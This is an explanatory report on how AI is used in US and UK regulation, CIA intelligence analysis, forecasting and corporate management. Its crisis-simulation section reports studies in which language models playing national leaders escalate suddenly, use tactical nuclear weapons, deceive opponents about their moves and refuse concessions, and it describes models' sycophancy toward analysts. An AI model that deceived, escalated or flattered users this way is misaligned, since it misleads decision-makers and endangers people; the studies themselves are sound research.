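In its AI strategy of October 2025, the EPA also proposed that AI could screen scientific studies for quality against preset criteria. It said AI could speed up decisions on pesticides too, by summarising and evaluating some of the studies that manufacturers must submit. The agency has said that its workload suits AI unusually well.

In the April 2026 National Law Review assessment, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig compared these plans with the EPA's list of its AI uses and judged practical adoption "much more aspirational than real". The list has 82 entries, but it seems to be cumulative, so it includes pilots, tools not yet in use and retired tools. Many of the current uses are ordinary office tasks such as scheduling, comparing documents and answering helpdesk questions.

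Only one deployed tool counts as "high-impact", the federal label for uses that need extra safeguards. It uses a model trained on past compliance data to help the agency choose which large producers of hazardous waste to inspect. Another tool, for checking whether landlords and renovators follow the rules on lead paint, was not yet in use.

The high-impact label leaves out some uses of AI that could affect a regulation. Federal guidance now applies it when AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision, so the EPA does not count the Region 8 tool that drafts replies to comments. The tool that ranks air pollution studies isn't on the high-impact list either, but if staff have time to read only 500 of 5,000 papers, its ranking determines which ones they read. The Biden administration's definition also covered AI that would "significantly influence" an outcome, which might have included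 a tool like this.

### How much AI the federal government uses

Every agency's list feeds into a yearly federal inventory. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

Large agencies, those with more than 15,000 employees, accounted for 76% of these uses in 2025, up from 69% in 2024. Five of these agencies have accounted for over half of the total in each of the past three years.

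| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses each, 2024 | Average uses each, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 employees) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000–14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

Part of the gap reflects size and mission. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and 166 of its entries support health and medical services. But large agencies nearly doubled their average number of AI uses in a year, while small ones added about one each. Anyone planning to give an important job to a small regulator shouldn't assume it will have the same tools as the Pentagon.

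The totals are a poor measure of how far government has changed. A helpdesk chatbot and a system that helps process benefits each count as one entry. Agencies fill in their own lists, and some offices aren't sure what to include. Clearer instructions probably account for some of the growth, but the lists leave out whatever DOGE did with AI. Where agencies gave the stage of a project, nearly 60% of uses were pilots or had not yet started.

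Brookings also interviewed current and former federal technologists, who described a cautious culture in which a pilot often depends on a supportive boss. The budget process begins 18 months before the financial year, so agencies have to guess what AI will be able to do by the time they can spend the money. Agencies also struggle to hire. Since the start of 2025, the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. Contractors built or helped build 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies said who built them.

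Oversight is also behind. Agencies must report how they test and monitor their high-impact uses of AI and how people can appeal, but in 2025 some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses. Agencies may have safeguards that they didn't report, but an outsider couldn't tell.

### What the British trials measured

An inventory can't show whether a tool helps. The British government has tried to find out by giving AI to civil servants and studying what happened.

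The UK government's largest AI trial ran from October to December 2024, when 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. Participants estimated their own time savings in a survey, and the trial had no comparison group working without Copilot. People are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without a tool, and those who like the tool may be more willing to answer questions about it.

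The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller evaluation over the same months, with 1,000 licences that went mostly to volunteers. Here too, most users (72%) were satisfied or very satisfied with the tool. The evaluators also observed people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. With Copilot, people summarised reports faster and better. They also wrote better emails, but saved very little time. They made slides faster but less accurately, and they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, although participants had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on that kind of work.

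The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. However, the evaluators said they had not set out to measure this and had collected little data on it, so the effect on productivity is largely unknown. The observed tasks also involved few people. Both trials tested models from 2024, so the results, particularly the spreadsheet one, may no longer hold.

The government's own tool for sorting consultation replies, called Consult, does a narrower job that is easier to check. It proposes a list of themes from free-text answers and sorts the answers into them. Its first live test, in 2025, was on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Officials checked the sorting, and the government reported that their corrections barely changed the ranking of the themes. In a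 later test, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

These figures come from logs and comparisons rather than users' impressions, but the government was testing its own product. Officials who see a machine's suggested theme before choosing their own may also accept it without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. The government's estimate that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year is a projection across all its consultations. Even a good ranking of themes, like an American sentiment count, can overlook the one comment that exposes a flaw in the policy, because that comment may not belong to a popular theme.

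### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to help revise its laws. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to build a system linking federal and local laws with court rulings, official procedures and public services. The system would track the laws' effects and suggest changes. At the launch, the government forecast that the system would make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

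The Emirates' political system may also allow it to move faster. The rulers of the seven emirates and the federal cabinet hold most of the power to make law, and the national assembly mainly advises. A proposal from the AI system would therefore face fewer of the steps at which an American rule can stall. Fewer people outside the government would also be able to catch a mistake or block a bad law.

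### What a court would need to know

No court appears to have ruled yet on a regulation that an agency is known to have drafted with AI. Judges have come close in two cases about grants.

In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon blocked the National Endowment for the Humanities from carrying out roughly $100 million in cuts that DOGE had arranged. Two DOGE staff members had given ChatGPT descriptions of grants and asked it to say, in 120 characters, whether each one involved DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of them testified that he had not defined the term. Techdirt (2026) reports that the judge found this method arbitrary and capricious. She also held that the cuts were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to direct them, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). On those grounds, she might well have blocked the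 cuts even if the staff had read every grant themselves.

The second case concerned new conditions on federal grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) reported in September that a judge had blocked the conditions after finding that health officials had supported them with studies that appear not to exist. Invented citations are a common sign of AI use but don't prove it. The judge didn't need proof of AI use, because a study that doesn't exist can't support a policy, whether or not AI invented it.

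An opponent could attack an AI-drafted rule in two ways. They could find errors in the published text, such as a false citation or a conclusion that the evidence contradicts, without knowing who or what wrote it. They could also argue that officials merely approved a machine's output when the law required them to weigh the evidence and public comments themselves. Ascher considers this second argument reasonable but untested. It could apply even to a rule with no visible errors, but the opponent would have to find out that the agency had used AI, and how.

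Dooling thinks the law may fail here. AI-written text can pass unnoticed, and courts apply a "presumption of regularity", which means they assume officials have done their jobs properly unless there is good evidence otherwise. The public has never known which employees wrote a given rule, or whether an outside group supplied some of the wording. Dooling argues that this was tolerable while people could reasonably assume the agency controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in her view AI destroys it. She accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking but wants people to make the policy decisions.

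The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", someone who reviews the AI's output before it takes effect. Skerry argues that checking a record properly, including looking for what the AI left out, would probably take longer than having experts compile it. She offers no measurements, and the claim is more plausible for a preamble with hundreds of scientific citations than for one that mostly repeats standard legal language. If she is right about the difficult rules, careful review would probably use up the time an agency saved by drafting them with AI.

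Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* observes, in its discussion of the humanities case, that language models are poor at resisting misguided instructions. A career lawyer told to justify a weak rule may warn the general counsel that it will lose in court. A model used in the lawyer's place is more likely to write the justification, which may be good enough to hide the weakness from a judge.

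Ascher wants opponents to press agencies, in court and in comments on proposals, to disclose any use of AI in a particular rule. So far, most evidence has come out in other ways. Transportation employees spoke to a reporter, and DOGE staff had to testify under oath. An agency that used AI discreetly and checked its citations might leave no such evidence.

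## What does AI change in intelligence analysis and crisis decisions?

Intelligence agencies publish far less about their work than regulators do. No law requires the CIA to post a draft assessment for public comment, and nobody can challenge an assessment in court as arbitrary. Outsiders rely mostly on officials' speeches and the profession's own journals. Researchers have also run experiments on related questions, such as how well AI forecasts world events and how it behaves when it plays a national leader in a crisis.

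### From collection to a decision

Suppose a president wants to know whether an army gathering on an ally's border is about to invade. Agencies first collect information. Satellites photograph the camps, listening stations intercept radio traffic, and case officers, who recruit and run spies, question their sources. Specialists then process the material by translating the intercepts and counting the tanks. Analysts work out what it means and draft an assessment. Colleagues and other agencies review the draft and argue over the wording. A briefer then takes it to the president, whose questions start the process again. The profession calls this the intelligence cycle.

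AI now does a lot of the processing of raw intelligence. The National Security Agency has software that identifies speakers in intercepted communications and translates more than 90 languages, so that its analysts can concentrate on the small share of intercepts that matter, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses computer vision to search images and video. By 2024, the CIA's OSIRIS platform was using a language model to summarise public sources such as foreign news (Aspen Institute, 2024). Analysts can also put questions to OSIRIS through a chatbot.

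The analysis itself is harder to hand over to AI. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, describes it as detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, choosing between competing interpretations, assessing confidence, bringing out dissent and building consensus. A model can do some of this in the border case. It could detect new field hospitals near the camps, or list five reasons why an army might move there. But somebody has to decide how much weight to give the hospitals, and if the navy's analysts think the army is bluffing, somebody has to make sure the president hears their view.

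Review has changed least. An analyst may get a list of correlations from a machine within seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to respond, someone to validate the sources, or a manager to approve the product. The Cipher Brief article, an opinion piece, warns that speeding up one step can make the next one worse, for example when faster collection gives the people who coordinate more material than they can handle.

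Some authors would therefore replace the cycle. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposes that teams of people and machines collect, analyse and distribute intelligence at the same time, adjusting each activity to the others. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that agencies change what they produce. A finished report leaves out most of the analyst's work, including rejected explanations and doubts about particular sources. With AI, an analyst could record all of this in a searchable log. A president who asked why the analysts had ruled out a bluff could then get an answer, and a later inquiry could find the step that went wrong. Neither proposal shows that an agency works this way now.

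### The CIA's AI-written report

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also said that it had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency plans to build AI "co-workers" into the software its analysts use. These would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against the agency's professional standards and flag trends for people to examine. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

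Other outlets described the report in stronger terms. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said AI had written the report "without human involvement" and that all the agency's analytic platforms would have AI co-workers within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called the report "fully autonomous" and said the agency had tested 300 projects in areas such as data processing and translation.

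"Without human involvement" is ambiguous. Somebody presumably chose the subject and gave the system access to the material, and a person may have read the report before it went out. None of the three accounts identifies the report's subject, its length, its users or the model that wrote it. They also omit whether anyone checked the report, how many errors it contained and whether its conclusions turned out to be right. An intelligence report could be a one-page digest of a foreign country's newspapers, which AI could have written quite well in 2024, or an assessment of whether China will blockade Taiwan.

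The CIA could test the quality of AI-written reports without publishing anything secret. It could give the same evidence to a model and a team of analysts, have experienced reviewers grade both reports without knowing who wrote which, and check the predictions a year later. If it has done this, it hasn't announced the results. For now, the report shows that the agency was willing to produce intelligence this way, but gives little evidence of how good that intelligence was.

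The CIA is also trying to adopt technology faster. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, its director, Ratcliffe (2026), said that buying a new system for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, and the security assessment at least nine more. He now wants to complete most acquisitions within six months, and claimed nearly 400 acquisitions in half a year. That would remove much of the adoption lag, although tools acquired quickly could still go unused. Like the Transportation Department's general counsel, who wanted rules that were "good enough", Ratcliffe said the CIA would not "make perfect the enemy of good". He promised to take "smart risks" and correct course as needed.

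### Which judgements should stay with people?

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, has published several articles on these questions. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as a form of delegation. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's meetings, and a military planner can't go and look at an enemy's missiles, so they delegate the work of gathering and interpreting this information to an intelligence service. In Martin's view, an analyst who uses an AI model delegates part of that job again. The president in the border example would be relying on a person who relied on a machine, possibly without knowing which parts of the assessment came from the machine.

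In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more worried about moving too slowly. He wants the agencies to rethink their whole craft, and he sets out six forms of what he calls software-defined intelligence, with investments and policy changes to support them. He fears that without such changes the American intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice. This is plausible, because a minister who can ask a commercial chatbot about a coup and get a decent answer in a minute may stop waiting for the classified version, even if it is better.

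Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst in naval intelligence, has nearly the opposite fear. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, he argues that software which rewards speed and easily read answers gradually makes it harder for analysts to understand a question deeply or to hold back when they don't know. Nobody intends this, and it rarely causes an immediate error, so managers may not notice it. He wants analysts to choose openly how to approach a question instead of letting the software determine it. For example, an analyst might mark a paper as a quick reading of the last six hours, so that nobody mistakes it for a considered view of the enemy's strategy.

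CIA officials say that people will still make the most important judgements. Lakshmi Raman, the agency's chief AI officer, leaves critical decisions, risk assessments and determinations of intent to humans, according to GovCIO's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and Ratcliffe said that only people can decide which path to follow.

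This line is hard to maintain in practice. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and often the only part a busy reader reads. If AI drafts "we judge with moderate confidence that the army will not invade" and an analyst barely edits it, it is unclear whose judgment it is. Triage raises the same difficulty as the EPA's ranking of scientific papers, because a system that puts 200 intercepts at the top of the pile and leaves 20,000 unread has already shaped the judgment about intent, whoever signs it.

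In The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, three former intelligence officers suggest treating an AI model like a spy. They recall spies who were articulate, well placed and right for months, but who had learned what their handlers wanted to hear and filled gaps in their knowledge with plausible inferences, some of which eventually turned out to be wrong. Language models have a similar tendency to agree with the user, called sycophancy. An analyst who asks for evidence that an army is bluffing will probably get a persuasive case that it is. The officers would ask how well a model has done on the particular kind of task at hand, and whether it admits when it doesn't know something. They say they are not AI experts, and their comparison is limited because a popular model can make the same mistake in every office that uses it, rather than misleading a single agency as a spy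 does.

### Forecasting against skilled humans

Intelligence analysts are often asked to forecast events, and researchers can measure AI's skill at this fairly directly. They ask people and models for the probability of a future event, then score the answers once the outcome is known.

Karger and colleagues built *ForecastBench* (2024) for this purpose, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs it. New questions are added regularly, some from prediction markets and others generated from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, a model can't have seen them in training. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an invasion a 20% chance, the score is 0.2², or 0.04, if it doesn't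 happen and 0.8², or 0.64, if it does. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The institute also adjusts for difficulty, since some forecasters face harder questions than others.

In October 2025 the institute gave superforecasters, people who had done outstandingly well in earlier tournaments, an adjusted score of 0.081 (lower is better). The best language model listed, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A straight line through the models' steadily improving scores reached the superforecasters' level around November 2026, though the margin of error extended more than a year past that date. The models available now are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so the gap may well have closed.

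In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting site, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants. Many of the entrants were keen amateurs, and several people finished ahead of the system. The cup uses peer scores, which reward forecasters for beating the other entrants. For each question, Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, subtracts the average of that logarithm for everyone else, and multiplies by 100. If one person gave 80% to an event that happened and the only other entrant gave it 60%, the first person gets 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6), or about 29 points, and the second loses 29.

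Intelligence agencies should take these results seriously. A cheap system that gives sensible probabilities on thousands of questions a day could warn analysts about countries nobody is watching. But both contests use questions with clear answers, and questions about a rival's intentions differ from those in several ways.

Analysts may never learn what a foreign leader intended. If the army goes home, the leader may have been bluffing, or may have planned to invade and lost their nerve. The Brier score for a forecast on "Will troops cross the border by 1 March?" would be the same in both cases, but a president deciding how to treat that leader next year needs to know which it was. Sometimes the leader hasn't decided yet, so there is no intention to discover.

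Unlike inflation, a rival also tries to mislead forecasters. A general who knows that the other side's software tracks field hospitals can build empty ones or hide real ones. A system's good record on past cases may then be what makes it easy to deceive. A warning can also change the outcome. If an accurate forecast leads the president to send reinforcements and the rival calls off the invasion, the forecast will look wrong in the records.

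Finally, forecasters in a contest answer questions that somebody has already written, while in intelligence, thinking of the question can be most of the work. Many people could have given a reasonable probability of terrorists flying airliners into buildings if somebody had asked them in the summer of 2001.

RAND's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World* (2026) argues that AI will make spies more valuable. As AI makes satellite images and intercepts cheaper to analyse, every country will have them, but a source in the foreign minister's office will stay rare. Such a source may also reveal what a leader intends to do, which huge amounts of data can't. AI will also fill electronic channels with forged documents and fake phone calls, and a human source can help tell what is genuine. The essay seems right about scarcity but slightly too confident about spies, who can also lie, misunderstand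 or work for the other side. Mulligan, who wrote it, is a RAND researcher and former case officer, and so may have good reason to defend the trade. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, makes a similar case.

Analysts can break some judgements of intent into questions that AI could answer. Those who think an invasion is coming should first expect signs such as blood supplies moving towards the border or diplomats' families leaving, and a model could estimate the chance of each. The analyst would still have to judge what the signs meant together.

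### Language models as national leaders

Several groups of researchers have asked what happens if language models make the decisions in a crisis themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. In each game, copies of the same model played eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from sending a message or signing a trade deal to invasion and nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. The researchers scored each action by severity to track how far a game had escalated.

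All five models escalated at times, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, even in games that began peacefully. They also tended to build up arms against each other. Nuclear attacks were rare, and the most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. Governments are unlikely to use that version, and the other models are now several generations out of date.

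In the same year, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with people. It gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models often broadly agreed on what to do, but they differed significantly on particular actions. The models were also poor at portraying different kinds of people. Their choices barely changed when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A staff that used such a model to play an enemy leader might therefore have been playing against the model's default tendencies.

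In 2025, Jensen and colleagues widened the comparison with a benchmark of 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts. Models from different companies varied a good deal in how likely they were to recommend force, and the same model could give different advice to different countries. A ministry that switched suppliers to save money might therefore get more warlike advice even though nobody had decided on a tougher policy.

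In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more recent models in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced a move and chose its real one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, on a ladder adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Occasionally an accident made a move more severe than the one the model had chosen.

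At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, however badly it was losing, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They deceived each other and reasoned at length about what the opponent believed. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. Deadlines also mattered a lot. In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained and usually lost, but it escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

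The 95% figure describes how these models behaved in this game. Payne wrote the scenarios, chose the escalation ladder and told the models what they were competing for, and a game that offers many nuclear options and few attractive ways to concede will probably produce more nuclear use. No lives were at stake, and the models may have treated the exercise as fiction, in which weapons introduced early tend to be used later. No human group played the same games for comparison. With 21 games and three models, small differences between the models could be luck.

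A real staff would use AI differently. A colonel might ask it for four options, after which a lawyer removes one, the defence minister opposes another, and the president chooses something that wasn't on the list. None of these experiments tested such a group. They are still useful because they can show that a model's advice may shift with the deadline, the supplier or the wording of the prompt. To find out whether the advice changes decisions, researchers would have to give similar crises to human staffs with and without AI and compare what they did.

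### How people use a machine's advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn came closer to that question in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how much testing the adviser had supposedly gone through, and measured how much each participant knew about AI and had used it.

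People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to show automation bias, meaning they relied on AI too much, and this bias levelled off at higher levels of knowledge. Reliance on AI also depended on the difficulty of the task and on people's confidence in themselves and in the system.

This was a survey of ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and a trained air defence officer might behave differently. But if the pattern holds in government and an agency gives thousands of people a new tool at once, a few weeks of use could move many of them from mild suspicion to too much trust. Training might get them past that stage, but according to *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a preprint primer for intelligence analysts, most analysts get little training in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them.

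Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry that officers who defer to software for twenty years may never learn to grasp a situation at a glance, and will then be unable to tell when the software is wrong. Officers develop this ability, which the Prussian general and theorist of war Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, through practice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also fear "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone uses similar models and so misses the same things. They did not test their argument with an experiment, and armies have had such worries about earlier technology. But a short trial would not show whether relying on software keeps officers from developing judgement, because the officers in the trial would have learned their trade without AI.

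### Does speed help in a crisis?

The clearest claim that AI has sped up a military campaign in 2026 comes from the Cipher Brief article on the intelligence cycle. According to the article, AI combined targeting data from across the battlefield in real time during Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day American air campaign against Iran. This supported strikes on roughly 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, a pace of machine-assisted decisions that the article calls unprecedented.

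AI quite plausibly shortened the planning, but the article doesn't report how long planners took to approve a target, or how long they would have taken without AI. The number of targets alone doesn't show whether AI sped up the work. By the US Air Force's count, the coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 used more than 29,000 bombs and missiles in about a month, with far less capable software, although several munitions may hit one target. The pace also doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

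Office work at the Pentagon seems to have changed much less. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) describes the work of action officers, the staff who prepare papers for senior leaders, and writes that if a revolution in white-collar automation is coming, "you wouldn't know it at the Pentagon". A military might therefore choose targets quickly while papers on whether to go to war still pass from desk to desk as they did twenty years ago.

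The case for speed is strong when there is little time to act. Ratcliffe said that the chance to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, lasted only minutes, so the intelligence had to be clear beforehand. A careful assessment is useless to an air defence crew if it arrives after the missile hits. Faster analysis can also leave more time to think. If a president expects an invasion in five days, an assessment that takes one day instead of three leaves four days for diplomacy instead of two.

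Faster intelligence doesn't give leaders more time to decide if they act as soon as the assessment arrives. They may feel they have to, because they suspect the other side has the same tools and will move first. Both governments would then have less time to decide than before.

How much the lost time matters depends on how often the first picture is wrong. Suppose that an invasion follows one in every hundred troop build-ups of a certain kind. A warning system detects 90% of real invasion plans, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. These figures are invented, but they would make it a very good system. Out of 10,000 build-ups:

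- 100 lead to an invasion, and the system gives a warning in 90 of them;
- 9,900 don't, and the system gives a warning in 495 of those;
- so only 90 of the 585 warnings, about 15%, are real.

A president who acted on the first warning would be wrong more than five times out of six. If the president instead waited for a second source that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, both sources would warn in 81 of the real cases and about 25 of the false ones, so a double warning would be right about 77% of the time. Waiting helps a great deal, but only if the second source really is independent. Algorithmic monoculture would do the most damage here, because another agency using the same model on the same satellite images will tend to repeat the first mistake. The president may then be much more confident but little better off than after the first warning.

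During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had six days between seeing the photographs of Soviet missiles and announcing his response. On the first day, he and several advisers leaned towards an air strike, but by the sixth he had chosen a naval blockade. American officials didn't know then that the Soviet forces in Cuba also had tactical nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Better intelligence might have found those weapons, and faster processing might have helped. But a quick and confident assessment that missed them, as the real assessment did, could have made the air strike look safer than it was.

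Agencies can make some decisions faster than others. They can let software redirect a satellite or wake an analyst within seconds, because a mistake means only a few missed photographs or some lost sleep. Ratcliffe's promise to experiment and correct course makes sense for decisions like these, and for buying software. It makes much less sense for a missile strike, which can't be undone if a second source later contradicts the intelligence behind it.

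## How does AI change the way companies are managed?

A company can reorganise more freely than a ministry or an intelligence agency. Its chief executive can quickly abolish a layer of managers, and in most industries the company is legally free to decide who approves a new product. A company that reorganises badly also loses money, so the results should show up sooner than in government. If AI is going to change how people run large organisations, companies are a good place to look for the first signs.

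### Why firms have layers of managers

One influential explanation of why firms need managers is that they solve problems other workers can't. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) argues that because it is hard to find the person who can solve a particular problem, a firm teaches its production workers to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists. At a bank, for example, a clerk handles ordinary loans, the branch manager handles unusual ones, and head office handles the most unusual.

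The number of layers depends on two costs. One is the cost of knowledge, meaning what it takes for somebody to learn to solve a kind of problem. The other is the cost of communication, meaning the time a manager spends on each question from below. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, put the second cost into a simple formula. Suppose workers can solve a share *z* of their problems alone, and each question takes up *h* of a manager's time, where 1 is the time a worker spends on one problem. A manager can then support *n* workers, where

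*h × n × (1 − z) = 1*

If workers can solve 90% of their problems and a question takes half as long as a problem, one manager can support 20 workers.

Suppose a firm has 100 such workers and every employee costs £50,000 a year. Teaching one person to solve the remaining 10% of problems costs another £4,000 a year. The firm can teach all 100 workers for £400,000, or spend £270,000 on five managers who know the answers, so it hires the managers. The table shows what happens if AI halves the cost of knowledge, and then halves the cost of communication too.

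| Cost of teaching one person | Manager's time per question | Cost of teaching everyone | Cost of managers | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | 0.5 | £400,000 | £270,000 | Five managers |
| £2,000 | 0.5 | £200,000 | £260,000 | No managers |
| £2,000 | 0.25 | £200,000 | £130,000 | Two or three managers |

When AI makes knowledge easier to acquire, workers make more decisions themselves, and a firm can do without a layer of managers once workers can learn everything their jobs require. Easier communication has the opposite effect, because workers then find it easier to ask a manager than to learn the answer, so the layer returns and decisions move back up. It also lets each manager support more workers, so a firm may employ fewer managers even though its workers decide less for themselves. A fall in the number of managers therefore doesn't show whether workers are making more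 or fewer decisions.

AI can make it easier for employees to acquire knowledge and to communicate with each other. For example, a chatbot can explain export rules to a junior clerk, or turn a rambling report into three clear questions for the boss. The balance between these two effects probably differs between firms, and even between departments that use the same software.

### When AI does the work itself

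Ide and Talamàs focus mostly on AI agents that instead take a job in the hierarchy. The effect on the people there depends on how capable the agents are.

If AI agents know about as much as the people who do routine work, firms give that work to the agents. The most knowledgeable managers switch to helping the agents. Some of the better workers move up into problem solving, and the remaining workers take their questions to less knowledgeable people than before. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that juniors used to do.

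If an agent knows as much as the managers, the movement reverses. The least knowledgeable workers take their questions to AI, some managers go back to routine work, and each remaining manager supports a larger team. So a company that reorganised around a mediocre agent might have to undo many of those changes when a better one came out. The same agent could also have opposite effects in two countries if it is better than the typical problem solver in one and worse in the other.

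In a third version of the model, AI can only give advice. This helps the least knowledgeable people most, since the AI doesn't compete for their jobs, but total output is lower than with agents that work on their own.

The model assumes that managers only answer questions, whereas real ones also check work, settle arguments and take the blame. It assumes that workers always know when they are stuck, but neither AI agents nor people always do. It also holds the speed of work fixed. If AI let each worker in the example get through three times as many problems, and the share they couldn't solve stayed the same, one manager could support only about seven workers instead of 20, so a company may need more managers when its workers get faster.

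### What companies say about their own use

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, or using them beyond experiments and pilots, in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. This is a stricter measure than the one in the Census Bureau's survey of American firms, which records only whether a business uses AI.

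Within companies, agents are still rare in any one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* found that 12% of all respondents were scaling them in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing. Knowledge management means storing and finding what a company knows, so agents used for it may lower the first of Garicano's costs.

Profits changed less. The share of respondents who said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Profits from AI may still have grown, because a firm counts the same in that 37% whether AI added 1% or 4% to its earnings. But the share who called the effect significant and attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI was also flat, at about 6%.

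That small group was more likely to redesign its work around AI instead of adding AI to existing routines. This fits the story of the electric motor, but good management might explain both the redesign and the higher earnings. The answers are also respondents' own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning companies.

In 2025, 32% of the survey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year. A year later, about half that share reported that it had. In 2026, 39% expected a decline.

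### Two reorganisations

In a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, about 41% of employees said their company had cut layers of management in the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, Fortune). Employees may not know whether AI was the reason, but two companies have publicly linked their cuts to AI.

Block, a payments company, has the more radical plan. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, set it out in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay with Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia, weeks after cutting 40% of his staff (Munis, 2026). They argue that hierarchy exists to pass information around. A leader can manage only three to eight people, so a large organisation needs many layers, and each one slows the information down. Block's staff mostly work remotely and leave a written record of nearly everything. AI would use these records to maintain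 a "world model" of the company, showing what people are building and what is holding them up, so managers would no longer have to pass this information on.

Three kinds of job would remain. Specialists would build and run the systems. Others would each be responsible for a problem for a time, such as why a certain group of shops keeps leaving Block, and could take people from several teams for 90 days. "Player-coaches" would develop the people around them while still doing technical work.

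Dorsey wanted to cut the layers of management between himself and Block's 6,000 employees from about five to two or three within the year, according to Mint's *Middle managers out; ‘player coaches’ and ‘org leads’ now steer the ship*. In a perfectly even pyramid, five layers would give each manager about four direct reports, three layers about nine, and two about 18. The plan therefore depends on AI raising the number of direct reports a manager can handle, which Dorsey and Botha describe as a human limit.

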